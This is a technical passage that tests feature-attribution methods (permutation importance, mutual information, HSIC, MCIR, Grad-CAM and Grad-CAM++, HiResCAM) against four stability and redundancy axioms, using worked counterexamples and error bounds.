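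*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) explains that ordinary t-tests are invalid for permutation importance scores because the variance of the estimate vanishes for null features. If the model ignores a feature, the loss difference is 0 in every row, so the t-test's standard error is also 0. Scores computed by leaving features out have the same problem. *Semi-knockoffs* offers a replacement test that works with any model and has finite-sample guarantees.

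### Model updates

For the training-trajectory axiom (A3), Sengupta and colleagues use dominated convergence, a theorem that allows a limit to pass through an average. If the model's output at each input varies continuously with the weights, the loss at each input approaches its value under θ as the weights approach θ. If the loss is also bounded, both averages in the score converge, and so does the score. The theorem requires convergence only at almost every input, so it also covers a decision tree whose split threshold moves slightly, provided the feature has a continuous distribution.

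The loss itself has to be continuous in the prediction, and the misclassification rate is not. Take the model 1/2 + θx1, which predicts class 1 when its output exceeds 1/2, and suppose the true class is 1 exactly when x1 is positive, which is the case in half of the rows. At θ = 0.001 the model makes no errors and shuffling x1 makes half of its predictions wrong, so x1 scores 0.5. At θ = −0.001 the model is always wrong and shuffling x1 halves its errors, so x1 scores −0.5.

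Dominated convergence also gives no rate of convergence for the score, but a direct argument does. If the loss changes at most K times as much as the prediction, and the outputs of two models never differ by more than η, then each average loss differs by at most Kη between the models, and the score by at most 2Kη. For squared error, with predictions and outcomes between −B and B, K is 4B. Permutation importance therefore satisfies A3 under function closeness, as interventional SHAP does.

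Models that agree on the data can still get different permutation scores, as the four models with identical predictions do. Fisher and colleagues therefore report the range of scores across all models with near-best accuracy. With conditional permutation, models get the same scores if they agree on every input that can occur. All four models give both copies a conditional score of 0.

### Shifted data and sampling error

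For the distributional-robustness axiom (A4), Sengupta and colleagues again consider only shrinking noise around one input. A bound for two datasets requires the loss ℓ(f(x), y) to be Lipschitz, with some constant L, in the features and outcome together. A shift between the datasets then changes the ordinary average loss by at most L × W1, where W1 is the Wasserstein distance between them, measured over both features and outcomes. The average loss after scrambling a feature changes by at most 2L × W1, because the shift affects both the redrawn feature and the rest of the row. Each score is the difference between these two averages, so it changes by at most 3L × W1.

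The squared error has no such L on unbounded data. Suppose the outcome is exactly 4x1, x1 has variance 1, and 0.01% of the rows move from x1 = 0 to x1 = 100, so their outcomes move from 0 to 400. W1 is only about 0.04, but the variance of x1 doubles, so the score of x1 rises from 32 to 64.

Scores also vary between samples from the same distribution, and a single random shuffle adds more noise. Fisher and colleagues avoid the shuffling noise by averaging the loss over all pairs of different rows, taking the scrambled feature from one row and everything else from the other. This average is a U-statistic, so it is an unbiased estimate of the scrambled loss and approximately normal in large samples. For the model 4x1 with 201 rows, a normally distributed feature and no noise in the outcome, the score of 32 has a standard error of 3.2, compared with about 3.9 for a single shuffle. Fisher and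 colleagues also derive error bounds that hold for all models in a class at once, if the class is not too complex.

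## Mutual information and HSIC

Unlike permutation importance, which needs a model to run the shuffled rows through, mutual information and HSIC need only paired values of a feature and an outcome. They score the feature by how strongly the two depend on each other. Both measures compute how far the joint distribution of the feature and outcome is from the product of their separate distributions, which it would equal if they were independent. *Solving Interpretable Kernel Dimension Reduction* (2019) explains that the measures differ only in how they calculate this distance. Mutual information uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and HSIC uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is built from similarities between points.

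### The two definitions

The mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = E[ln(p(X, Y) / (p(X) p(Y)))],

where p stands for a probability or a density. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Suppose X is a fair coin, coded 0 or 1, and Y always equals X. Each pair that occurs has probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 under independence, so the information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Relabelling the values of X one-to-one changes nothing, so a temperature gets the same score in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

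HSIC starts from a kernel, a function that returns the similarity of two values. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) uses the common default, the Gaussian kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2s²)).

The bandwidth s sets how far apart two values can be and still count as similar. From n rows, one builds a matrix K of the similarities between all pairs of feature values and a matrix L of the similarities between all pairs of outcomes. The estimate is

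HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the averages of rows and columns. The score is high when rows with similar feature values also have similar outcomes. With Gaussian kernels, the true HSIC is 0 only if the two variables are independent. This formula estimates the square of the discrepancy, although some papers, such as *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems* (2020), use the name HSIC for the discrepancy itself.

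*Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) notes that HSIC, unlike mutual information, takes geometry into account through its kernel. The drawback is that the score depends on the kernel's bandwidth, s. For the coin and its copy, HSIC is 0.25 at s = 0.1, 0.039 at s = 1 and 0.000006 at s = 10.

The bandwidth can also change the ranking. Let x1 and x2 be independent, each −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model return 3x1² + x2. With a bandwidth of 1 for the output, the scores are as follows.

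| Feature bandwidth | HSIC of x1 | HSIC of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.0078 |

A wide kernel is nearly linear over the range of the data, so HSIC detects little beyond ordinary covariance, and x1 has no covariance with its square. If the kernel is very narrow and no two rows share a feature value, K approaches the identity matrix for every feature, so all features get the same estimated score.

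### The label or the model's output

In a credit dataset, the outcome could be the true label (whether the applicant defaulted) or the model's output (the predicted risk). This choice determines whether a feature's score measures its dependence with actual defaults or with the model's predictions.

A mutual information or HSIC score between a feature and the label depends only on the dataset, so retraining or replacing the model leaves it unchanged. The score therefore satisfies the training-trajectory axiom (A3) only vacuously, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't explain a model, because a feature such as income gets the same score whether the model relies on it or ignores it.

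A score between a feature and the model's output depends on the model, but it still gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use if that feature correlates with one it does. Below, the outcome is the model's output unless stated otherwise.

### Small changes in the input

As with permutation importance, the stability axiom (A1) constrains only the local versions, which here measure dependence between a feature and the output across noisy copies of one input. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that both local versions satisfy A1 under regularity conditions, including the existence of densities. Simple networks violate the density condition. For max(x1, x2) with Gaussian noise, the output exactly equals x1 in some of the noisy copies and x2 in the rest. If the output were independent of a feature, the two would match exactly with probability 0, so the mutual information is infinite for both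 features at every input and noise width. An estimate from samples would be finite, but its size would depend on the estimator and the number of samples.

Local HSIC needs only a model with a Lipschitz constant L. Suppose the input moves by δ while the noise stays the same.

1. The differences between the noisy feature values stay the same, so K does not change.
2. Each output changes by at most L‖δ‖, so the difference between two outputs changes by at most 2L‖δ‖.
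3. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth t has a slope of at most 0.61/t, so each entry of L's matrix of output similarities changes by at most 1.22L‖δ‖/t.
4. HSIC is an average of these similarities multiplied by centred feature similarities, which lie between −2 and 2. It therefore changes by at most about 2.5L‖δ‖/t.

Kinks do no harm here either.

### Duplicated features

Each score depends only on one feature and the outcome, which is enough to determine whether the redundancy axiom (A2) holds. For the model 3x1 + x2, where both features are the same fair coin flip, the mutual information scores are as follows.

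| Version of A2 | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | Yes: 0.69 and 0.69 |
| Unchanged survivor | Yes: 0.69 before and after |
| Zero for the copy | No: 0.69 |
| Preserved total | No: 1.39, compared with 0.69 for the merged feature |

HSIC has the same four results if the copies have the same bandwidth. On this model, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP and permutation importance all failed the unchanged-survivor test. But the total HSIC score grows with every copy, so someone who keeps the ten highest-scoring features may get ten copies of one measurement.

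Sengupta and colleagues mark both mutual information and HSIC as violating A2. In their proof, they argue that if x2 equals x1, then x2 gets the same positive score as x1 instead of 0, which treats A2 as requiring a zero score for the copy. Their formal axiom is closer to requiring that the remaining feature's score stay the same when the copy is removed, which mutual information satisfies for exact copies. In a footnote to their results, they say that both measures are invariant under the collapse operation, the paper's way of merging two features into one, and so achieve perfect redundancy scores, which is hard to reconcile with the proposition that both violate A2.

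The footnote also needs a condition for HSIC. The collapse operation adds the copy to the remaining feature, so an exact copy doubles that feature's values. Doubling leaves mutual information unchanged but affects HSIC in the same way as halving the feature's bandwidth. In the coin example, with all bandwidths fixed at 1, HSIC rises from 0.039 to 0.085. It stays the same only if the feature's bandwidth also doubles, as it does when set by the common rule of using the median distance between points.

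That rule still does not cover nonlinear copies of a feature. If x2 is the exponential of x1, each determines the other, so their mutual information scores are equal. But their HSIC scores generally differ, because the exponential stretches some distances more than others.

### Model updates

Mutual information fails the training-trajectory axiom even for linear models. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal features, and let the model output x1 + θx2. The mutual information between x1 and the output is ½ ln(1 + 1/θ²).

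| θ | Mutual information of x1 (nats) | HSIC of x1 (both bandwidths 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.31 | 0.0723 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0734 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.0734 |

When θ is small, each tenfold reduction adds about 2.3 nats to the score of x1, even though the models' outputs become almost indistinguishable. When θ is 0, the output determines x1 exactly. The axiom therefore fails whether closeness is measured between the models' parameters or between their functions. If the weight of a nearly irrelevant feature shrinks from one checkpoint to the next, the score of a different feature can rise greatly.

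Adding noise to the output before scoring caps the mutual information. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the score of x1 approaches 2.31 as θ approaches 0. But this cap depends on the chosen noise level, so it isn't a property of the model.

The problem is milder if the outcome is the predicted class. Suppose two models choose between two classes and disagree on a share q ≤ 1/2 of the rows. Knowing one model's class leaves at most −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) nats of uncertainty about the other's, so a feature's mutual information with the predicted class can differ between the models by at most this amount. For q = 0.01, the limit is 0.056 nats. The score is therefore continuous, although for small q the limit is much larger than q.

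HSIC also satisfies A3 under function closeness for numerical outputs. The argument is the same as for small input changes, with L‖δ‖ replaced by η, the largest difference between the two models' outputs. With a fixed output bandwidth t, the score changes by at most about 2.5η/t. The outputs need to be close only on the data, because HSIC doesn't evaluate the models anywhere else. Conditional SHAP shares this advantage but needs an estimate of the conditional distributions.

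### Shifted data

For the distributional-robustness axiom (A4), Sengupta and colleagues again let the noise around one input shrink and conclude that both measures satisfy it. Mutual information can jump from infinity to 0 between datasets.

Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let Y be the fractional part of nX. With n = 10, for example, X = 0.237 gives Y = 0.37. The graph of Y against X consists of n steep parallel lines, which fill the unit square more densely as n grows. Replacing X with a random point from the same interval of width 1/n makes the pair independent and moves X by 1/(3n) on average, so the Wasserstein distance from independence is at most 1/(3n). Yet the mutual information is infinite for every n, because Y is always an exact function of X.

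HSIC shrinks along with the distance. For Gaussian kernels with bandwidth s, it is at most 1/(9n²s²) in this example, or 0.0011 for n = 10 and s = 1. In general, if both bandwidths are s, the square root of HSIC changes by at most 3W1/s, where W1 is the distance between the joint distributions of features and outcomes. This bound holds even if the data are unbounded. A few extreme rows could double a permutation importance score, but they barely change HSIC because no kernel similarity can exceed 1.

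The fractional-part example rules out other dependence measures besides mutual information. The review *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) mentions seven properties that Alfréd Rényi proposed in 1959 for any measure of dependence. Two of them require a score of 0 when the variables are independent and the maximum score whenever one is a function of the other. Any measure with both properties must jump in this example. HSIC is continuous because it gives low scores to exact relations that vary too fast for its kernel to resolve.

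Mutual information has the same problem when Y is a class label. If Y is 1 when the whole-number part of nX is odd and 0 otherwise, the mutual information between X and Y is ln 2 for every even n, while X and Y approach independence as n grows.

Suppose a data leak copies a continuous label into a feature's column in 1% of rows, and the feature is independent of the label in the other 99%. The mutual information between them is infinite. If the feature and label have the same distribution, HSIC is 0.0001 times what it would be if every row were copied. An auditor looking for leaks would prefer mutual information, while someone monitoring explanations from month to month would probably prefer HSIC.

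### Estimation error

Users see only estimates of mutual information, which can behave quite differently from the true value. The simplest estimator sorts the values into bins and applies the definition to the observed frequencies. With ten equally likely bins per variable, the estimate can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats. In the fractional-part example with n = 10, each bin of X covers the full range of Y, so the binned information is 0 although the true information is infinite.

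Binning also makes the average mutual information estimate positive for features that are independent of the outcome. If such a feature has *a* bins and the outcome has *b*, the average estimate from *N* rows is about (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1)/(2*N*) nats. With 1,000 rows and ten outcome bins, an irrelevant feature with ten bins gets about 0.04 nats, nine times as much as an irrelevant yes-or-no feature. Ranking features by raw estimates therefore favours those with many distinct values.

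Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid bins but become less accurate as the number of variables grows. The Gaussian-copula method converts each variable to a normal distribution by rank and then uses only correlations. It is easy to compute but can miss relations that are not monotone, and detecting such relations is one of the main reasons to prefer mutual information to correlation. For example, its estimate for a standard normal x and the output x² is 0 in large samples.

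HSIC avoids estimating a joint density. Its estimate for independent variables is also slightly above 0 on average, but the excess falls in proportion to 1/n. For two independent standard normal variables and bandwidths of 1, the excess is about 0.18/n, or 0.0018 with 100 rows. The true score is 0.073 when one variable is an exact copy of the other. A larger practical problem is the size of K and L, which have n² entries each.

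### MCIR

Neither measure can tell whether a feature adds anything to the others. The Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio (MCIR), which Sengupta and colleagues developed, tries to do this by conditioning on related features. *Balancing Explainability-Accuracy of Complex Models* (2023) contains an early form with a proof that it lies between 0 and 1. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, give the current definition:

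C_i = 2U_i / (U_i + J_i).

For each feature i, the method selects a neighbourhood of strongly related features. U_i is the information that feature i adds about the output Q once the neighbours are known, I(Q; X_i | neighbours). J_i is the information that feature i and its neighbours carry together. If both are 0, the score is 0. The version in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, the February 2026 paper that proposed the four axioms, lacks the score's factor of 2. Since U_i never exceeds J_i, that version can't exceed 1/2, although the paper describes it as approaching 1 for a feature with entirely new information.

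The February paper lists MCIR as satisfying all four axioms, but MCIR's behaviour on near-copies casts doubt on this. In an example from the MCIR paper, x2 is a noisy copy of x1 with correlation α, and the output is x1 + 0.5x3 plus independent noise of variance 0.25. All three features are standard normal, and x3 is independent of the others. If x1 and x2 are each other's only neighbour, the formula gives these scores.

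| α | Mutual information of x2 | MCIR of x1 | MCIR of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The copy gets no credit at any α, as intended. But the score of the feature that the output uses falls as the copy becomes more accurate, and at α = 1 both get 0. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this and note that dependence alone can't show which of two exact copies is the original. A user could break the tie by putting x1 in the neighbourhood of x2 but not the reverse.

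| Version of A2, for exact copies | Each copy is the other's neighbour | x1 is a neighbour of x2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Yes: 0 and 0 | No: 1 and 0 |
| Unchanged survivor (x1 stays) | No: 0 before, 1 after | Yes: 1 before and after |
| Zero for the copy | Yes, but the original gets 0 too | Yes |
| Preserved total | No: 0 instead of 1 | Yes: 1 + 0 = 1 |

The "after" score is 1 because x1 then has no neighbours, and any informative feature without neighbours gets the maximum score. The asymmetric rule looks better in the table, but it makes the explanation depend on which column is listed first.

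The February paper also claims that MCIR keeps the total importance of weather stable when a dataset contains both temperature and heating degree days, a measure of how far the temperature falls below a threshold. But on winter data, where every day is below the threshold, each of these features determines the other. With symmetric neighbourhoods, both score 0, so the total importance of weather falls to 0.

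MCIR also fails A3. Suppose the model returns x1 + θx3 and x3 is independent of all other features, so its neighbourhood is empty. The score of x3 is then 1 for every nonzero θ, even 0.001, and 0 when θ is 0. If x3 instead has one neighbour, x4, which the model ignores and whose correlation with x3 is 0.7, the score of x3 approaches 0.68 as θ shrinks and still drops to 0 at θ = 0. The ratio discards the size of the effect, so a negligible contribution can receive a high score.

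Selecting neighbours adds another jump, which breaks A4. One screening rule in the MCIR paper admits only features with an absolute correlation of at least 0.60. In the example with the noisy copy, raising α from 0.59 to 0.61 moves the data by a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.02. Below the threshold, both neighbourhoods are empty and x1 and x2 both score 1. Above it, x1 scores 0.85 and x2 scores 0. Sengupta and colleagues say in the MCIR paper that a shift can change the neighbourhoods and the ranking, and that the method does not guarantee robustness to arbitrary shifts. However, this shift is mild and of the kind A4 is meant to cover.

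The MCIR paper defines a global score, which satisfies A1 only because it doesn't depend on an individual input. The February paper instead describes MCIR as a way of reweighting another method's local attributions. With fixed nonzero weights, the reweighted attributions would jump wherever the original ones do.

How well the method detects redundancy depends on which features are in the neighbourhood. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal features, let x3 be their sum divided by √2, and let the output be x3 plus noise of variance 0.25. Then x3 scores 0 given both x1 and x2, because it adds nothing to them, but 0.81 given x1 alone. Sengupta and colleagues tested their automatic procedure for choosing the neighbourhood's size on 48 combinations of sample size and penalty settings, and it chose a single neighbour in every repetition. One neighbour was enough to detect the pairwise redundancy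 in their data, but it would miss the redundancy of a feature that is the sum of several others.

The method also requires J_i to be finite, which can fail for a model with continuous output. If the model returns x1 + x3 and x3 is a neighbour of x1, the two together determine the output exactly, so U and J for x1 are both infinite and the ratio is undefined. Estimation error is a second limit. If the estimates of U_i and J_i are each within δ of the truth, the estimated score is within 8δ/(U_i + J_i) of its true value, provided δ is at most a quarter of U_i + J_i. With δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 when U_i + J_i is 0.8, but it exceeds the whole range of the score when U_i + J_i is below 0.08. The paper's theorem on stable rankings therefore excludes features with small U_i + J_i, although small model updates cause the largest jumps for these features.

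### HSIC Lasso and partial information decomposition

HSIC Lasso, which Makoto Yamada and colleagues introduced for feature selection, scores all features together. It approximates the centred matrix of output similarities by a weighted sum of the features' centred similarity matrices. The weights must be non-negative, and a penalty λ applies to their sum. A feature gets more weight if it depends strongly on the output and less if it depends strongly on features that already have weight.

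Exact copies have the same similarity matrix, so the fit depends only on the sum of their weights. Suppose the output equals a standard normal feature x1, the feature x2 is a copy of x1, all bandwidths are 1, and λ is 10% of each feature's HSIC score of 0.073. The best total weight is then 0.9. The splits (0.9, 0), (0.45, 0.45) and (0, 0.9) fit equally well, and merging the copies gives a single feature with weight 0.9. HSIC Lasso therefore satisfies preserved total here, but whether it satisfies equal shares and unchanged survivor depends on which solution the software returns. For near-copies, a small change in the sample can move the weight from one to the other.

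Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, gives shared information a separate entry. For two features, it writes

I(Q; X1, X2) = R + U1 + U2 + S.

R is the redundant information that either feature provides, U1 and U2 are the information unique to x1 and x2, and S is the synergy, which is available only from both features together. The two marginal scores are R + U1 and R + U2. If both features and the output are copies of the same fair coin flip, R is 0.69 and the other parts are 0. The duplicate adds no information, and the shared credit can go to the pair instead of to either copy.

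The decomposition also shows that the numerator of MCIR counts synergy as unique information, because conditioning on x2 leaves U1 + S. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent fair coins and the output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. All 0.69 nats of information they carry about the output are synergy. If each coin is the other's neighbour, MCIR gives both a score of 1. If screening by correlation leaves the neighbourhoods empty, both score 0, because neither coin alone carries any information about the output. Sengupta and colleagues say in the MCIR paper that their method doesn't identify synergy separately.

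The main difficulty is that R, U1, U2 and S are four unknowns, but the measurable quantities I(Q; X1), I(Q; X2) and I(Q; X1, X2) give only three equations. The fourth has to come from a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about that definition. If the output records two fair coin flips, Williams and Beer's definition gives a redundancy of 0.69 nats even though the flips are independent, while several later definitions give 0. The number of parts also grows from 4 for two features to 18 for three and 7,579 for five. And since the parts must add up to the mutual information, at least one of them must jump when the total does.

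## Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM explains image classifiers by scoring regions of the image instead of individual pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a channel, a coarse grid of numbers (activations) showing where the filter's pattern appears. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, the grid has 14 × 14 locations. Grad-CAM combines the channels of one convolutional layer into a heatmap for a chosen class.

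### How the heatmaps are built

Let A_k(p) be the activation of channel k at location p, after the layer's ReLU. Let y be the network's score for the class before softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, and let g_k(p) = ∂y/∂A_k(p) be the gradient at that location. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradients over all Z locations to get one weight per channel, and then add up the weighted channels:

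w_k = (1/Z) Σ_p g_k(p),

heatmap(p) = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k(p)).

The final ReLU removes locations with a negative sum, which probably belong to other classes. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and rescales the values to the range 0 to 1.

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, CAM, which works only for networks that average each channel over all locations and then apply a single linear layer. In those networks the gradient is the same at every location in a channel, and the two methods give identical maps. ResNets and DenseNets have this design, but VGG-16 does not.

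Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, objected that averaging favours large objects. In their example, three channels respond to the object at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 locations, with activations and gradients of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The Grad-CAM weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts fade from the map. Grad-CAM++ keeps only positive gradients and gives each location its own coefficient:

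w_k = Σ_p α_k(p) ReLU(∂Y/∂A_k(p)), with α_k(p) = Y″ / (2Y″ + S_k Y‴).

Here S_k is the sum of the channel's activations, Y″ and Y‴ are the second and third derivatives of Y with respect to A_k(p), and Y is a smooth function of the score. Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose Y = exp(y). If the later layers contain only linear and ReLU units, α then simplifies to 1/(2 + gS), and a location with a positive gradient g adds

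exp(y) · g/(2 + gS)

to the channel's weight. The factor exp(y) is the same for every channel, so it disappears when software rescales the map. Without it, the three weights in the example are 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4. The largest is now 1.8 times the smallest, compared with 7.5 times under Grad-CAM.

This evening-out requires gS to be large compared with 2. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found that on a sample image most values of gS in VGG-16 lay between −0.2 and 0.15, so the coefficients were all close to 1/2. A similar pattern held over 10,000 images. Grad-CAM++ is therefore nearly the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to 0.

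They compared the methods by multiplying each image by its heatmap, which darkened low-scoring regions, and measuring the network's confidence in the correct class. On 4,219 images, using gradients of the softmax output, confidence was 27% higher with Grad-CAM++ than with Grad-CAM, and 25% higher with a version of Grad-CAM that keeps only positive gradients. With gradients of the raw score, the increases were 24% and 16%. Grad-CAM++ and the positive-gradient version match less closely on the raw score, but most of the improvement seems to come from dropping negative gradients.

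### Duplicated channels

Sengupta and colleagues argue that the redundancy axiom (A2) is not well defined for Grad-CAM++, because merging two input features doesn't correspond to any particular operation on a heatmap. This is true of input features, but channels can be redundant too. If an engineer duplicates a channel and halves the weights from each copy to the next layer, the two contributions add up to the original signal. The network still computes the same function, so a consistent method should return the same heatmap. This requirement is the preserved-total version of A2, applied to channels.

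Grad-CAM passes because each copy has the original activations and half the original gradients. Each copy's weight is therefore w_k/2, and together the copies contribute w_k A_k(p) at every location. An unequal split of the outgoing weights gives the same total, because the copies' gradients still add up to the original gradient.

Grad-CAM++ fails because S, which appears in the denominator, does not halve when the gradient does. With g = 1 and S = 10, a location adds 1/12 to the original channel's weight. Each copy has a gradient of 1/2 and gets 0.5/(2 + 5) = 1/14 from that location, so together the copies get 1/7 instead of 1/12.

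When there are other channels, the difference remains after rescaling. Suppose one channel has activation 10 on the left of the image and 0 on the right, a second has 0 on the left and 10 on the right, and the class score is the sum of the two activations of 10.

| Heatmap (left, right), rescaled to a maximum of 1 | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| First channel duplicated | (1, 1) | (1, 0.58) |

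With n copies, the location's total contribution is g/(2 + gS/n), which rises towards g/2 as n grows. Lerma and Lucas object that nothing in the method's derivation favours exp(y) over exp(λy) for another positive λ. Using exp(λy) changes the contribution to g/(2 + λgS), apart from factors common to all channels, so choosing λ = 1/n changes the heatmap exactly as n copies of every channel would.

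In practice the violation is probably small. For gS = 0.15, near the top of the usual range that Lerma and Lucas observed, duplication raises the contribution by less than 4%. Plain positive gradients pass the test when the outgoing weights are halved, but fail if the split gives the copies opposite signs. For example, if the copies get 2 and −1 times the original weights, a positive gradient g becomes 2g and −g, and discarding the negative part doubles the total.

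### Small changes in the input

For the stability axiom (A1), the heatmap counts as a vector with one score per location. Sengupta and colleagues' Proposition 65 states that Grad-CAM++ does not generally satisfy any of the four axioms. On A1, they mainly argue that a channel's weight can change abruptly when a gradient changes sign, because ReLU(g) switches on or off. But ReLU is continuous, so a sign change alone causes no jump. For example, if a gradient rises from −0.001 to 0.001, ReLU(g) rises only from 0 to 0.001.

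They also argue that α can become arbitrarily large as its denominator approaches 0. This cannot affect the heatmap when the score is exponential. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so S is at least 0, and the denominator 2 + gS is at least 2 when the gradient g is positive. The contribution g/(2 + gS) is therefore at most g/2 and changes at most half as fast as g.

On rectified channels, the coefficient's denominator can approach 0 only if the gradient g is negative, and ReLU(g) is 0 for those terms. Lerma and Lucas recorded coefficients from −1,398,101 to 559,241 across their 10,000 images and concluded that the computation was numerically unstable. But on rectified channels, all such extreme values are multiplied by 0.

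The argument does apply to some other versions of the method. If the chosen layer can have negative activations, a channel with g = 1 and S close to −2 gets an enormous weight. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also derived a version that uses the softmax probability as Y, and its weights can blow up even with rectified channels. In the simplest case there are two classes, and the chosen layer affects only the score of the explained class. At a predicted probability of 0.9, the coefficient is

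α = 0.8/(1.6 − 0.46gS),

which has no limit near gS = 3.5, where the gradient is positive. With the raw score y in place of Y, as in Sengupta and colleagues' statement of the formula, α is 0/0 almost everywhere in a ReLU network, because the second and third derivatives are 0.

Genuine jumps come from the gradients. Suppose one channel has activation a and is active only on the left of the image, another has activation b and is active only on the right, and later layers use a ReLU to compute max(a, b). If a is slightly larger than b, only the first channel has a nonzero gradient, so the heatmap highlights only the left. A tiny change that makes b larger moves the whole highlight to the right. This happens with both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The proposition also mentions such switching inside ReLU networks, so its conclusion about A1 is correct for networks in general.

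The most common architecture, in which a single linear layer follows the chosen layer, is an exception. With or without global average pooling, the gradients do not depend on the image, so Grad-CAM's channel weights are constants and the heatmap before rescaling is a weighted sum of activations followed by a ReLU. Activations in a convolutional network are Lipschitz functions of the image, even though the convolutional layers contain ReLUs, so the heatmap is too. Grad-CAM++ is also locally Lipschitz in this case, since its weights depend smoothly on S and y. VGG-16 lacks this guarantee because it has ReLUs in the dense layers after its last convolution.

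Rescaling heatmaps for display can still turn a small difference into a large one. The raw heatmaps (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) are almost equal, but after each is divided by its highest value, users see (1, 0) and (0, 1). A stability guarantee for the displayed heatmap requires the highest raw value to stay well above 0.

Averaging over noisy copies of the image makes the jumps smaller, as it does for Integrated Gradients. *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (2019) averages the gradients this way before computing the map, but according to *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), the averaging can suppress fine detail.

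### Model updates

Results for the training-trajectory axiom (A3) are much the same under parameter closeness. A small change in the network's weights changes the raw heatmap only slightly when a single linear layer follows the chosen layer, but the heatmap can jump when ReLUs follow it. For example, if the later layers compute max(a, θb) and a = b, a tiny change in θ around 1 moves the whole highlight, just as it switches the Integrated Gradients scores. The explanation in Proposition 65 is again sign changes and vanishing denominators, but these do not cause the failure for the exponential score.

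Both methods fail function closeness, even for networks with a single linear layer. Consider a network that takes a two-pixel image and outputs the value of the right pixel. One channel copies the image, and a second copies it shifted one place to the left. The final layer can use either the first channel's right location or the second channel's left location, and the output is the same for every image. For the image (0, 1), the first network's Grad-CAM map is (0, 1/2) and the second's is (1/2, 0), so they highlight opposite sides. Any weighted average of the two final layers also gives the same output, so training could drift from one to the other without changing a prediction.

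*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) describes another way that ordinary CAM breaks implementation invariance. Adding the same constant to every class's map leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but alters the displayed map. For example, dividing the map (3, 1) by its maximum gives (1, 0.33), but adding 7 to both locations first gives (1, 0.8). Subtracting the minimum before dividing fixes this problem but not the one with the shifted channel.

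### Shifted data

For the distributional-robustness axiom (A4), a bound on average heatmaps requires smoothness only in the layers above the chosen one. Suppose that, over the range of the data:

- the vector of all activations has length at most R and changes at most K times as much as the image;
- the vector of all gradients g_k(p) has length at most M and changes at most H times as much as the activations.

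A change in the image alters the channel weights and the activations. Bounding the two effects separately and adding them shows that the raw Grad-CAM map is Lipschitz with constant

K(M + HR)/√Z.

The division by √Z comes from averaging the gradients over Z locations. If the model stays fixed, the transport argument shows that the average map changes by at most this constant times W1. With a single linear layer on top, H is 0 and the activations don't need an upper limit, so the bound holds even for long-tailed data.

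A similar argument covers Grad-CAM++ on bounded data if the software omits exp(y) and uses y directly, as Lerma and Lucas recommend. If the software keeps the factor, the raw map grows exponentially with the score, multiplying by about 2.7 each time the score increases by 1. Sengupta and colleagues' case against A4 relies on the same unlimited α as their case against A1, so it doesn't apply to the exponential score with rectified channels.

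### Regions the model does not use

A stable heatmap can still highlight the wrong location. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) trace this problem to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. Suppose a network has one channel with three locations and a linear layer that gives each location its own weight.

| Location | Weight in the linear layer | Activation | Contribution to the score | Grad-CAM |
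|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Middle | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | −1 | 3 | −3 | 2 |

The average gradient is 2/3, so Grad-CAM gives each location 2/3 × 3 = 2. The middle has no effect on the score and the right lowers it, but the map highlights both as strongly as the left. Grad-CAM++ gives equal scores here too.

HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's alternative, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

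HiResCAM(p) = Σ_k g_k(p) A_k(p).

In a network that ends in one linear layer, that layer computes the score by summing these products and adding its bias, so HiResCAM returns the contribution column of the table. The proof does not extend to networks with several dense layers. With global average pooling, every location in a channel has the same weight, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same result.

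Draelos and Carin measured the mean distance between Grad-CAM maps and the true contributions for 20 object classes in two networks. It ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, which shows that the averaging matters in trained networks. HiResCAM's distance was 0 throughout, as the proof guarantees. In chest scans, Grad-CAM suggested that a model had based lung findings on the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM placed the evidence in the lungs.

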